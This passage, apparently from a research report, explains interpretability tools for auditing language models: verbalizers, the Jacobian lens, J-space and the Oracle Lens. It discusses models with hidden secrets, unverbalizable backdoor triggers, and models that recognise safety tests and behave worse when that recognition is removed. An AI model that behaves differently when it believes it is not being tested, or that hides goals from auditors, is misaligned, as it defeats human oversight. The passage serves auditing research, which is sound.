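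Bersia and Gaintseva found blind spots in oracles trained on a model with a secret, and a reconstruction loss could have a similar weakness. If a secret added the same vector to every activation, the reconstructor could learn to add that vector automatically, and mentioning the secret in the verbalizer's explanation would not improve the reconstruction. In this model, the revealing explanations appeared mostly at the token that opens the assistant's turn, so the information was probably not constant across activations.

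A 12–15% success rate is useful when an auditor can make many attempts and verify the results, but most attempts failed. The researchers also used earlier knowledge of this model to choose the layer, reading activations from just before the midpoint, where a previous study had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the concept that connected them. When the agent could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, it found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit.

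### What a model can put into words

All these methods assume that the important information in an activation can take the form of ordinary language. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which of a model's representations it can report. They developed the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in an activation would affect the final layer at the same token and later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J, and the scores for the vocabulary are

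scores = W · norm(J h)

where W is the model's usual output matrix and norm is the usual rescaling. The logit lens is the same formula without J. With J, the lens picks out words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first.

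The researchers use the name J-space for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can express. They split the representations of various concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space, and the inside parts accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item in the category. Swapping the inside parts brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside parts at the same strength.

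A model can also use information that is not in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words. When they asked for the next word's part of speech instead, "adjective" was among the lens's top words as Claude read the same passage. Anthropic reports that in other experiments, when the researchers blocked Claude's J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

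Even a perfectly honest model, asked by an auditor about its own processing, can apparently report only a small part of what it represents. A probe or a verbalizer does not necessarily have this limit, because it receives the whole activation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that some information may be impossible to put into words. A hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be one example, since mechanistic tools have detected triggers that models could not describe.

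The Jacobian lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues' Oracle Lens, described in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), addresses this by training a model to describe activations in longer phrases. Nanda's team repeated some of the original Jacobian lens experiments on the open model Qwen3.6 27B. The lens worked for multilingual tasks and misspelled words, but the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is less capable or because the team made a mistake. Nanda thinks the original paper establishes that models have some kind of working memory, and that the Jacobian lens gives an imperfect view of it. He expects the lens to be more reliable for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

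The lens offers a second way to look for unstated suspicion. On safety tests it found words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when Gurnee and colleagues removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved worse. Nanda is cautious about the removal experiments because they may work partly by stopping the model from writing such words. He is also not fully convinced that natural language autoencoders detect suspicion well. He regards agreement between the two methods as only modest support for both, because both depend on how the model represents its vocabulary and could therefore share errors. If the lens showed signs of unstated suspicion during a test, he would raise by "a moderate amount" his estimate that the model had recognised the test.
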